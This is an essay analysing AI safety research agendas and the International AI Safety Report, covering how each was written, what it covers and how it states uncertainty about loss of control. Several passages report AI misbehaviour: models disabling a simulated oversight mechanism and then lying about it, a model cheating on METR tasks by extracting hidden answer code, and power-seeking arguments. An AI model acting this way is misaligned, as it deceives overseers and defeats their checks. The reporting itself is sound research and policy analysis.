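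- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups five problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the system the wrong objective. Oversight is difficult when the objective is right but impractical to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift arise in learning, even when the objective is correct.

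"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned a distant worry into a problem that machine-learning researchers could work on. Philosophers had feared that a superintelligent AI with a badly specified goal would sacrifice whatever the goal left out. Amodei and colleagues described an agent that learns by trial and error and earns rewards only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in its path, the agent will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no value.

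Researchers can propose solutions to a problem in this form and see where they fail. For example, designers could penalise the agent for any change to the room, measured as the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between its present and initial states. The agent would then resist every change, including changes made by people. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is unsafe for a robot carrying something heavy. Or they could limit the agent's influence, as measured by empowerment, a quantity from information theory. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of influence, because the agent can either press it or not.

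"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not rank its five problems. It listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems it had left out, and supported research on all of them. The five therefore did not cover harms such as a biased system turning someone down for a loan or a criminal using AI to attack someone. The 2015 agenda had included the law and economics of AI as well as the computer science. The narrower list was easier to turn into experiments, and the paper's title applied the term "AI safety" to it.

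Later writers adopted the headings. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark and goes through its five problems. It also describes the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simulated test environments. In one of them, an agent has to reach its destination without irreversibly changing its surroundings. The 2020 research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* places many of its own directions under the 2015 priorities and explains how it differs from *Concrete Problems*. Eight years after *Concrete Problems*, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to introduce safety, but notes that Hendrycks and others have since widened the subject to include monitoring and effects on whole systems.

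This is good evidence that *Concrete Problems* gave the field a vocabulary, but weaker evidence that it changed what people worked on, since robustness and safe exploration already had research literatures, which Amodei and colleagues reviewed. Similar wording in a funding call doesn't prove that it did, either. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a later programme run with Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures, seeks systems that are robust to extreme events, which resembles distributional shift. But Open Philanthropy had been involved in the field since the 2015 grants and could have got the idea elsewhere.

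### A third of the budget

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, 24 researchers released what they called a "short consensus paper". Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, listed five areas in which research needed breakthroughs:

- oversight and honesty
- robustness
- interpretability, which means understanding the inner workings of models
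- risk evaluations
- emerging challenges, such as AI that learns to feign obedience

Oversight and robustness had been on the 2016 list. Side effects and safe exploration were no longer headings, probably because researchers had turned from agents like the cleaning robot to large language models. With "emerging challenges", the authors brought back some of what *Concrete Problems* had avoided, including failures that researchers had seen only in theoretical models.

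The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced a consensus paper by "top AI experts" (*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, 2023). That description makes it easy to miss that the paper's 24 authors chose the areas themselves and that the consensus was theirs.

They didn't rank the five areas against one another either, but they did prioritize safety relative to the rest of AI research. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to spending on capabilities, though if the other two-thirds went to capabilities, that would be twice as much. The paper doesn't explain why the share should be a third. It is also unclear what would count as safety or ethical use. A company could get much closer to a third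 by including content filters and work on making its products more reliable. Open Philanthropy worried about the same kind of relabelling, but far more money would be involved here. None of the authors listed an AI company as their affiliation, so they were not offering to spend their own employers' money.

*Science* published a revised version in May 2024, with a 25th author and a new title, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The demand for a third of the budget remained, but the number of research areas rose from five to nine, in two sets. One set concerns how to make AI systems safe, and the other is meant to help governments regulate AI and to limit the damage when safety measures fail. The authors split risk evaluation into several areas and added research on society's resilience and on inclusive development, meaning methods to reduce bias and take account of the many populations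 that AI affects. The preprint had mentioned discrimination as a present harm but had not given it a research area. The authors also added a call for safety cases, in which developers have to argue, with evidence, that their system is safe.

The demand for more safety spending doesn't seem to have closed the gap. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues wrote that investment in AI capabilities continued to outpace safety efforts.

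### From a list of problems to a "consensus"

Six of the eight people who planned the first Singapore Consensus in 2025 had co-written *Managing AI Risks*: Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. Another, Tegmark, had co-written the 2015 agenda. The planners based their draft on the International Report and 13 other sets of research priorities, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. A problem could therefore be included because it was already in one of these sources, or because a participant suggested it in the rounds of comment before the final text.

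Song and colleagues relied on comments rather than on a poll about each item, as at Asilomar. This makes it easier to add a problem than to remove one, since a participant who thinks an item is unimportant loses little by leaving it in. The result was a long, unranked list under three headings:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe harms are, including by giving outside auditors secure access to models.
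- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and checking that it does so.
- **Control:** monitoring systems after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong.

Song and colleagues explained verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" The 2015 agenda had used the same questions. This overlap may not reflect the agenda's lasting influence, because the ideas come from systems engineering and Russell and Tegmark worked on both documents.

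The document also points out "areas of mutual interest", where competitors have little to lose by sharing research, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Focusing on these areas is a practical way to get rivals to cooperate, but the most dangerous problems may fall outside them.

Although the planners stressed that technical solutions were necessary but not sufficient for safety, they excluded policy research, which narrowed the 2025 list. It includes research on measuring AI's effects on labour, but not on what governments should do about them. The 2015 agenda had included questions about retraining, taxes and basic income, which are relevant to people who might lose their jobs to AI.

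The hosts described the result in stronger terms. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, they wrote that it reflected the "shared priorities" of more than 100 experts. IMDA, the Singapore government agency that helped organise the exercise, referred to problems "considered to be of highest priority". But experts who took part in a round of comments would not necessarily have put those problems first.

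The second edition, which followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, is more selective. Bengio and colleagues sorted problems into seven policy areas and listed under each the research that experts judged most urgent. They didn't rank the areas or explain how the experts reached those judgements. For loss of control, the priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. For mental health, they include real-world trials with gradual release, as in medicine. The 14-member steering committee now included the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

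The new edition also has a fourth main heading, societal resilience, which was a subsection of "control" in 2025. The authors made it a main heading because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report goes beyond research priorities to what companies should do now. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

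The 2026 edition includes some claims that go beyond research priorities, such as the claim that a major biological attack enabled by AI "may be possible within months or years". The stated purpose of the process was to agree on what to research, so the "consensus" in the title does not necessarily cover this forecast.

Some of the problems do not mainly need more research. Bengio and colleagues judged the science comparatively mature on child sexual abuse material and AI-generated nude images of real people. They said the obstacles were a lack of common standards, insufficient adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. They added that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies needed stronger incentives to use them.

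## How does the International AI Safety Report select its claims?

The planners of the Singapore Consensus could accept most suggestions, because adding a research problem to a list does little harm. A scientific assessment needs stricter selection because it makes claims about the world, and someone has to decide which of them the evidence supports. Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the International Report, ultimately makes that decision.

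### Who decides

The 30 nations at the Bletchley summit agreed in November 2023 to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an independent international report. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the web page for the first full edition, the UK as host commissioned Bengio and supplied a secretariat from its AI Safety Institute. The government called the project the "State of the Science" report until February 2024, when it changed the name and announced the Expert Advisory Panel and a set of guiding principles. The UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* named the IPCC as one inspiration for the principles.

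The principles and the procedures that go with them appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, its writers and its content, including the wording. The procedures formally applied only to the interim and first full editions, but Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process for the 2026 edition. In outline, it works like this:

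1. The chair settles the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat advises him and handles the recruitment.
2. The writers, more than 30 of them for the 2026 edition, draft the sections under chapter leads and two lead writers.
3. Outside specialists review the early drafts.
4. The team puts together a single draft, and the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on it.
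5. The writers and the chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate".
6. Under the 2024 procedures, panel members also see a near-final version. The chair and secretariat try to bring them to agreement, and if that fails, the chair decides. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in the report.

None of the reviewers can block a finding, so the writers don't have to weaken a claim until 30 governments accept it. But this leaves a great deal to the judgement of Bengio, who also chose the writers. He has strong public views on AI risk, and he advised on the pause letter and co-wrote *Managing AI Risks*, so a reader who thinks he is too worried has some reason to check whom he appointed. His 24 senior advisers for 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of his worries, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known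 for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Their involvement makes a one-sided text less likely, although a list of names doesn't show how many of their comments were accepted.

About 30 civil society organisations commented on the 2026 draft as outside reviewers. At least five of them, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had an affiliate on the writing team. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but reviewers are probably less likely to object to a section that a colleague drafted.

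Governments and companies can influence the report's content but cannot veto it. Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. Governments nominate the panel, however, and the nominees whom Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, thanked for their work on the first full edition included officials from the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office and Kenya's ICT ministry. Japan nominated an executive from Sony. Companies that build frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also reviewed the text, and the writers accepted some of the suggestions they received. Official descriptions of the governments' role conflict. In the February 2024 press release, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but a year later the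 UK government's page for the first full edition stated that there was "no industry or government influence over the content".

### The missing country

The 2025 edition listed Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce as the American member of the panel. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short supplement published that November, still counted 30 countries. The 2026 edition lists 29, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States is the only country from the 2025 edition that is no longer listed.

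Bengio confirmed at the launch that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The reason is not publicly known, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked. The US may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The second explanation fits the tone of Vice President Vance's speech at the 2025 summit, but it is still a guess.

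The decision made little difference to the text, because panel members advise on it but do not approve it. American researchers and companies continued to take part. OpenAI was on the list of reviewers in 2026, though not in 2025.

Panel members also have the job of promoting the findings in their own countries, according to *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government's notice of the panel's membership. The absence of a US member may therefore matter more after publication, because nobody now has that job in the country with most of the leading AI companies.

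### What counts as evidence

The 2024 principles commit the writers to "citing only high-quality sources" but don't require those sources to be peer-reviewed, because the field moves too quickly. The principles don't define "high-quality", so the writers must judge, for example, whether a careful blog post is better evidence than a hurried conference paper. The principles also require them to weigh evidence impartially, acknowledge its limitations, and be open about their sources and about contributors' interests.

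The rule lets in a lot of material from AI companies. Readers can spot much of it by the asterisks beside reference numbers. In the 2026 edition's table of general-purpose AI systems, for example, the references for OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all have asterisks, while the one for Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, has none. But readers can't assume that every source without an asterisk is independent of the industry. The reference for AlphaFold 3 has no asterisk, although Google DeepMind helped to develop it and published the work in a scientific journal.

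The main argument for admitting company documents is that companies often know things that outsiders don't. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues relied on the developers' own reports for this. Much of the evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks also comes from companies' security teams. If Bengio and colleagues had waited for academics to confirm these findings, policymakers would have learned of them much later, or perhaps never, since they note that outsiders know very little about the models companies use only internally.

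The argument against relying on companies' disclosures is that companies choose what to disclose and outsiders often can't check it. The Second Key Update used developers' own figures when it reported that the success rate of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, had fallen somewhat, though attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Companies have an interest in showing that their defences are improving. A warning that a model might help to build a weapon also advertises how capable the model is, even though such admissions look more trustworthy because they seem to go against the company's interest.

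On balance, leaving company documents out would be worse, because an assessment of frontier AI would then rely heavily on older or less capable models. The asterisk usefully shows where a claim comes from, but readers still have to judge how far to trust it.

Outside testing doesn't fully solve the problem either. METR, a US non-profit, evaluates advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026). For its November summary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR wrote the first draft, and Anthropic could then review and edit it (METR, 2026). METR disclosed both arrangements, and they don't show that either company changed a conclusion. But readers wouldn't learn about them from a label based only on who published the document.

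The 2026 edition also uses scenarios and forecasts, which are not research findings. It presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, that range from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and it treats all four as plausible. The forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and skilled amateurs. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% probability that the progress of 2018 to 2024 would be repeated in two years, while the amateurs gave 8%. These numbers are a useful record of what informed people expected, and policymakers need some basis for planning, but peer review cannot turn predictions into observations.

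### A narrower scope

The chair's control over scope had its clearest effect in 2026. The first full edition had sections on bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues restricted the second to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they dropped those four subjects. Sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research and development also disappeared from the table of contents, but the footnote omits them.

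Bengio writes in his foreword that the team narrowed the report's scope after "extensive consultation". He argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN Panel. The introduction links the narrower scope to the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before there is enough evidence and waiting until harm may be done. That choice is hardest where scientists know least, so the writers concentrated on those areas. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at the 2023 summit emphasised the safety risks of frontier AI.

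These reasons are sensible but not conclusive. As the writers acknowledge, the same declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the mandate would have supported the wider scope too. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the selection either, because AI-generated scams and intimate images stayed in, although Bengio and colleagues describe their harms as well documented. It is also somewhat odd to give a risk less attention because researchers have already established that it is real. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", had objected to the pause letter on similar grounds.

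Relying on the UN Panel was also somewhat risky, because it had not yet published anything. Its preliminary report came out five months later and covered human rights and environmental implications, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Until then, a government official who read only the International Report would have found no section on either topic.

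The excluded subjects still appear in the report, but as possible limits on AI progress or as weaknesses in performance. The largest training runs of 2030 may need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and the report discusses whether the US can build enough power infrastructure, with little about the effect on the climate. It treats training data as a resource that may run out, whereas the 2025 edition also had a section on whether using the data infringes copyright. Some of the material on bias remains, but it is used to show that AI capabilities are uneven, not that AI treats some people unfairly. In one study, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US and only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

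The 2026 edition no longer had a section on market concentration, which is perhaps the strangest omission. When Bengio launched the edition, he said in an interview, published by Transformer as *Yoshua Bengio*, that people paid too little attention to how AI could create or preserve monopolies, or help politicians tighten their hold on power. India's technology minister even named concentration of power in his foreword as one of the subjects the edition reviewed.

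### Gaps instead of recommendations

The 2024 principles rule out policy recommendations. The 2026 edition instead points out what researchers don't yet know, including in passages headed "Evidence gaps", which the writers intended as a guide for future research. For example, they found very little evidence on whether AI that automates AI research would greatly speed up progress. They could not say how much human supervision such research would need, or whether slow, large-scale experiments would hold it back. Other gaps arise when companies don't tell researchers how they train and safeguard their most advanced models, though the writers accept that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information.

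These passages resemble the lists of research problems in *Concrete Problems* and the Singapore Consensus, and they could influence funders in the same way. But each one follows a review of the evidence, so a reader can see why the writers thought something was missing. The narrower scope also affects them, because a report without a section on copyright won't cover what research on copyright is needed.

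The International AI Safety Report avoids telling governments which laws to pass, but it in effect makes some mild policy recommendations. Its section on future capabilities concludes that the gaps make "contingency planning across multiple scenarios essential". It also advises monitoring particular indicators, such as tests on real-world tasks, and says that regulators will need to consider frameworks that can cope with rapid change. Most people who accept the evidence would probably agree with these recommendations, but someone who thinks that regulation should wait for proof of harm might not.

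Bengio was more direct in the *Transformer* interview. He said AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he added that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. Journalists and their readers may not keep the two roles apart, even when he does.

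### How quickly the findings age

Writing for the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front warning people to read the risk assessments with these results in mind. Until recently, he had thought the breakthrough on one abstract reasoning test was out of reach.

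The team published two Key Updates between the full editions. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". This update, published in October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, had risen from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. The November update covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

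The updates seem to have been faster to produce partly because they had less review. The acknowledgements in the first list five people who gave comments, and those in the second list three, not counting people who helped with formatting and copyediting. Neither update lists any companies or civil society groups as reviewers, whereas the 2026 edition lists dozens. Lighter review is reasonable for a short document about recent events, but the updates have the same title and chair as the full report, and few readers will check the acknowledgements to see that the review was different.

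Findings about the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete can quickly become outdated. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best 50% horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. In the February 2026 edition, they put it at about two and a half hours and the 80% horizon at about half an hour. The 80% horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, they wrote, agents would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

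The 2026 edition used only evidence from before December 2025, so its figures were already a couple of months old when it appeared. By 21 February, less than three weeks after publication, METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%:

| Success rate | February 2026 edition | METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 21 February 2026 | Increase |
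|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2.5 hours | 14 hours 30 minutes | nearly sixfold |
| 80% | about 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | about twofold |

At one doubling every seven months, the 50% horizon would have taken almost a year and a half to grow that much. The comparison is not exact, because METR had meanwhile moved to a larger set of tasks. The more cautious 80% figure, which the writers put at the front of the report, grew less but still doubled.

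The task set used to measure the models was also becoming too easy. In January 2026, METR (2026) said that even its new set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the set "nearly saturated". A test like this can show that a model is very good, but not how good.

In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a different test and on information from Anthropic. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving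 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure as well as improving. As the standard tests become less useful, outside evaluators may depend more on what companies tell them, which makes the question of company evidence more pressing for the next edition.

The 2026 edition also stressed an "evaluation gap", meaning that AI systems do better in tests than in real work. This warning has aged better than the half-hour figure from February, which was badly out of date by November 2026. That month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described a trial of six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two models that topped Epoch AI's own index of capabilities.

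As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have announced a third Key Update or a 2027 edition. The report's institutional future was never fully settled. In 2025, the UK government agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term international home for it. A year later, the secretariat's staff still came from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

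## How do the reports express uncertainty and disagreement?

Loss of control is one of the most disputed risks in the International Report. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention given how severe the consequences could be. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

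### "Some experts" and "others"

This breakdown is useful because each part has its own evidence. To escape control, a system would need to hide its behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans and resist attempts to shut it down. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But AI agents in 2025 still lost track of long tasks, and they couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves.

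A capable system would also need a tendency to use these abilities against people's wishes. The evidence for such a tendency comes mostly from small failures. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether the misbehaviour of existing systems foreshadows anything worse. Deployment also matters, because an agent that can create new computing resources in the cloud has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. A regulator could limit those opportunities without first settling whether a system has the abilities or the tendency to misuse them.

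However, the report doesn't show how many experts are in each camp. It cites six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not, but a count of sources isn't a count of experts. It also doesn't show how strongly anyone holds these views, since "implausible" could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

The camps are also hard to match to the three factors. The sceptics' reasons are about capabilities and monitoring, and the section doesn't include how many experts on either side expect capable systems to be well behaved. This matters because people can reach the same overall estimate for opposite reasons. Suppose one expert sees an 80% chance that AI will become capable enough and a 5% chance that such a system would try to undermine control, while another reverses the two numbers. If both see a 50% chance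 that people would deploy the system somewhere it could succeed, both arrive at 2%. But a big advance in capabilities should barely change the first expert's estimate and greatly raise the second's.

The section also switches between two questions. Its opening summary is about whether loss of control will happen, whereas the main text contrasts people who think extinction plausible with people who think such catastrophes implausible. People may divide differently on these questions, since someone could think loss of control quite likely without expecting a catastrophe. In the 2025 edition, Bengio pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse, and that person might expect loss of control to be similar.

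The writers were following the UK government's 2024 principles, which require them to state clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge "where and why" they disagree, but not to say how many disagree or by how much. Words can convey some of this without a poll. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* of May 2024 (Bengio, 2024) reported that economists considered a dramatic, AI-driven decline in the demand for labour "relatively fringe". That is a rough measure, and the writers may have misjudged the profession, but it is much more informative to a minister than "some economists" and "others".

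### How the wording changed

The three editions describe loss of control, and opinion about it, in different ways:

| Edition | What counts as loss of control | What experts think of its likelihood | What current systems can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | Implausible; likely; or unlikely but severe enough to consider | Broad agreement that they pose no significant risk of it |
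| January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Implausible; likely; or of "modest" likelihood but severe enough to consider | Experts agree that they create no meaningful risk of active loss of control |
| February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Implausible; or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity | Early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level required |

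The description of the third camp's view changed from "low-likelihood" in 2024 to "modest-likelihood" in 2025. In 2026 the writers merged this camp with the one that considered loss of control likely. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 80% can both call it likely enough to merit attention, so readers of the latest edition no longer learn that some experts expect loss of control. The writers don't explain the change. They may have wanted to save space or found the old categories too neat. The new wording isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

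The definition changed too, which makes it harder to compare opinions over time. A loss of control that people could reverse at enormous cost fits the 2026 definition, but it fits the 2025 one only if there was no clear way to regain control. The 2026 executive summary still uses the 2025 wording, so that edition contains both definitions.

Bengio was more careful in 2024 than in 2025 when citing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction as evidence of expert concern. In the 2024 interim edition, he wrote that several hundred AI researchers had signed it, "though without explicitly referring to loss of control". In the 2025 edition, he wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign, which was surely true of some signatories but not necessarily all.

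Some of the earlier explanations were more informative than those of 2026. According to the interim edition, the disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control was or when AI might become capable of it. In its executive summary, Bengio added that different views on risks like this one often come from different expectations about what society will do to limit them. If so, two experts who agree about the technology can still judge the risk very differently because one has more faith in governments.

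The 2025 edition discussed mathematical models in which most sufficiently capable, goal-directed systems would seek power or resist control, because an overseer might interfere with whatever goal they had. Bengio also explained that some important models of this kind wrongly assume a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training. The 2026 section leaves this discussion out.

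Bengio also wrote in the 2025 edition that if AI progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out that systems would develop the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years, but that they were unlikely to if progress was slower. "Extremely rapid" and "unlikely" are both vague, but because the judgement is conditional, readers at least know to revise their view if the pace of progress changes.

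### The Irish dissent

The writers' phrases summarise disagreement among experts in general, but the report's contributors also disagree with one another. The 2024 and 2025 editions said that contributors continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", and the 2026 edition says that they "differ on some points". None of these statements specifies the questions.

The UK government's procedures let members of the Expert Advisory Panel have their remaining objections noted in a footnote or an appendix, so they could be more specific about where they disagreed. The procedures didn't give the writers or senior advisers this option.

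The 2024 interim edition ends with an appendix called "Differing views". Both of its entries are from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, one of the panel's 32 members. In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could give the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

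In his second note, he said he wanted future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover regulations that could reduce the harm. He also called it a significant omission that the report lacked material on human rights assessments conducted before companies build and deploy AI systems.

The first note received more attention. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) quotes it when discussing the limitations of the interim edition, and connects it with the decision to cover only risks, when many countries and companies care at least as much about the benefits of AI. The paper's list of limitations doesn't include his point about human rights.

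The next edition sounded somewhat more positive. Its introductory pages say that, most of the time and in most applications, AI helps people and organisations be more effective. Seoighe may have influenced this, but there is no public record of how the writers responded to him. The report later moved in the opposite direction on human rights, as the 2026 edition leaves the broader effects on rights to other assessments.

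The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no appendix of differing views, but this doesn't mean that everyone on the panel agreed with the text. A dissent could still be in a footnote, where few people would notice it. Noting a disagreement was optional, and a government's nominee might well prefer to raise it privately. The published procedures also covered only the interim and first full editions, and the 2026 edition's account of the review process doesn't mention dissent notes. That edition doesn't explain even the most conspicuous disagreement of 2026, the US decision not to back the report.

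A dissent note is more informative than the phrase "some experts" because readers can see who objected and to what. It would have been valuable to have notes from a senior adviser who thought the loss-of-control section was too alarming and from another who thought it was too mild.

### Scenarios and forecasts

The 2026 edition added two ways to describe an uncertain future. The first is a set of four scenarios for AI in 2030, which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, developed from evidence and expert advice. Each scenario comes with an explanation of how it might happen and a historical analogy:

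- **Progress stalls.** AI systems can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help. The analogy is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- **Progress slows.** AI systems are useful assistants that can use a computer and handle longer tasks, but they are poor at learning new skills. Antibiotic discovery slowed down in a similar way after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones.
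- **Progress continues.** AI systems can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month, with people giving only high-level directions. The analogy is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years for five decades.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and can revise their own strategies, though they still mostly lag behind in physical work. DNA sequencing sped up like this between 2000 and 2020, as new methods replaced old ones.

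The scenarios are much more concrete than "rapid progress", and a ministry could test its plans against each of them. But Bengio and colleagues do not assign them probabilities. They call all four plausible and say that experts have reached little consensus on which is the most likely. This makes the scenarios almost impossible to refute, since even if AI in 2030 resembles the third one, that would not show the other three were wrong.

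The main advantage of specific forecasts is that readers can check them more precisely than a statement such as "many experts expect further progress". The 2026 edition includes several from the Forecasting Research Institute, including one about FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. Experts forecast a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and a 50% chance that it would reach 75% by 2030. One result can't discredit a 50% forecast, but if AI kept reaching such scores years early, readers would have a reason to suspect that the experts were too cautious.

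In the Institute's pilot study on a possible speed-up of AI progress, AI forecasting experts gave a median estimate of 20% and skilled generalists gave 8%. In scenarios where AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%". This presumably refers to the generalists, since the experts started at 20%.

The conditional figure suggests that much of the gap between the two groups was about whether AI would become good at long research projects, and that they disagreed less about what would follow. The loss-of-control section could include a similar forecast for each of its three factors, but it has none. The 2026 edition's numbers are about what AI will be able to do, and it still describes the dispute over whether people will keep control of AI only in words.

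### The IPCC's fixed terms

The IPCC gives its authors a standard vocabulary for uncertainty, usually called calibrated language. Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010) set out the current system, which has two scales, in their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report on Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties*.

The first scale measures confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the least.

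The second scale is for the likelihood of an outcome, when the authors can quantify it:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

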